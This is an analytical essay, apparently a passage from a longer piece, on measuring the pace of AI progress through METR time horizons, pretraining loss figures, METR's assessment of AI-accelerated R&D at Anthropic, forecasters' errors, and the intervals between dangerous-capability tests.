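The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the results.

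The 50% figure is an average across two-hour tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Newer models are nearly too capable for METR's current tasks to measure. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours.

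The range is too wide to confirm this apparent leap. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a long-run doubling time of 196 days. At that pace, a five-hour time horizon would have grown to about six and a half hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is within the range.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more trustworthy than its estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because if METR had overestimated every human time by half, every horizon would be too long in the same proportion and the doubling time would stay the same. The check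 could not cover the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also make the doubling time wrong.

*How to game the METR plot* correctly points out that one extra solved task can move a horizon a lot when the test contains few long tasks. Its harsher objection, that a steady exponential trend follows almost automatically from the choice of curve, goes too far, because successive models that solved no new tasks would produce a flat line whichever curve was used.

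The more serious difficulty is that a model's time horizon can rise suddenly without a sudden improvement in the model, because task difficulty does not increase evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

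METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI.

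METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Gains on checkable tasks remained exponential, but models were weaker where the work required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. Similarly, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard for an employee on Epoch AI's own office work.

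### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it has no ceiling at 16 hours and doesn't require measuring how long tasks take humans. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed that developers adopt loss, expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure of progress. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code.

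Two days later METR published an analysis. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a bend in February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the bend and at a rate of about 17% a year after it. An ordinary scaling law predicts instead that, if compute grows at a steady rate, each year's fall in loss will be slightly smaller than the last.

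This comes closer to a proper break than most claims, since it has a baseline of more than three years and a very large change. The measurement is less secure, because it comes from one company and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the sample of unseen code is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the loss by itself.

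Training data may matter too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, declined to compare their models by loss on a fixed text because the models were trained on different datasets. In their small experiments, better data contributed about three times as much to efficiency since 2019 as better models. If OpenAI's recent training text resembles its own code more than earlier training text did, loss on that code would fall faster than loss on other text.

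The timing also has a fairly ordinary possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The graph offers some support for this. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the unusually large GPT-4.5 had already reached about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. On this account, the break is like the delayed release in the example above, and the fast decline should end once the backlog is used up. If AI is instead speeding up the research itself, the decline should continue.

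Loss and capability can change separately, so the sevenfold figure does not mean that abilities are improving seven times as fast. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly with almost no change in loss, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports the reverse mismatch in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but the ECI and METR's index, the MCI, did not. METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when they answer.

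Some abilities appear only when loss falls below a certain level, at least when the training text stays the same, so if loss falls faster, some of them should appear sooner. The graph doesn't show which ones. As Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published it, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the graph.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on an index of benchmarks called the AECI (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up by helping with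 research, but it had no decisive evidence.

Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Outsiders can therefore examine the graph of scores but not most of the reasons for thinking AI was responsible. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

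The graph alone is consistent with other readings. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and this also fitted the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), accepts that progress has accelerated but questions whether AI assistance is the cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration, the frontier should now be moving at about four times its original pace, but each company's pace has doubled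 only once. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same technique later. This is a strong objection, and it can't be answered from the public evidence.

### Surprised forecasters

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd was among those whose forecasts were too low. He had predicted a best score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

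A miss of 62 points could come from steady progress, because percentage scores rise fastest in the middle of the range. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), rise by 1.5 every four months. A model that starts at 10% then goes to 33%, 69% and 91% within a year. A forecaster who expected a third of that progress in log-odds would predict 33% and be wrong by 58 points, although the trend never changed. Showing a break in FrontierMath scores would require the earlier scores on such a scale and a jump larger than their usual scatter.

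The pattern of errors in Todd's review also suggests that the forecasts were poor. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records in other fields, were furthest off, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If progress had broken sharply from the past, it should have surprised company leaders too. They may have had better information, or they may have been habitual optimists who happened to be nearly right this time.

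Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting 8-hour horizons by then. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. He wrote that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, despite big increases in reinforcement learning.

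Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how surprise can come from the choice of baseline. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, mostly by extending the 2019 to 2025 trend and adding a little for a possible recent speed-up. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 made that forecast look much too conservative. Greenblatt had already estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025. Starting from five hours in January, that rate gives about 33 hours by the end of December, which is well above Cotra's central guess but within the forecast's range of 15 to 40 hours.

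### How far ability can move between tests

Developers test for dangerous abilities at intervals, so their safety policies assume that a model that passes with some margin will not become dangerous before the next round. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra compute. Google DeepMind's first policy, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase. A fourfold increase is also about the furthest ahead that anyone has forecast a jump in ability from models that still score at chance.

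Current rules rely more on reviews at set stages and on forecasts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This works only if a model does not gain a dangerous ability unnoticed within one stage. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies when the company expects a speed-up, even if it has not observed one. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. A forecast can give earlier warning than a test, but only if the forecast is good.

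Pachocki proposes that each company adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until it has reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but warned that loss doesn't measure anything that reinforcement learning adds. The 22-point ECI gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much that can be. It equals about a year and a half of progress at the rate the ECI record rose between March 2025 and March 2026, and a limit based on loss alone would have accounted for almost none of it. Lorica notes that a limit on pretraining could encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

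A fixed interval between tests becomes less safe when progress speeds up. If a capability index rises by 15 points a year and models are tested every three months, it rises by just under 4 points between tests. At twice that pace, it rises by 7.5 points, so a margin that was adequate in 2025 might not be adequate now.

Even a margin adjusted for the faster pace relies on the dangerous ability rising along with the average. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The doubt is reasonable. Building a weapon requires a particular set of skills, and a test of the finished task may show little progress until a model has nearly all of them, as with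 a cyberattack of many steps.
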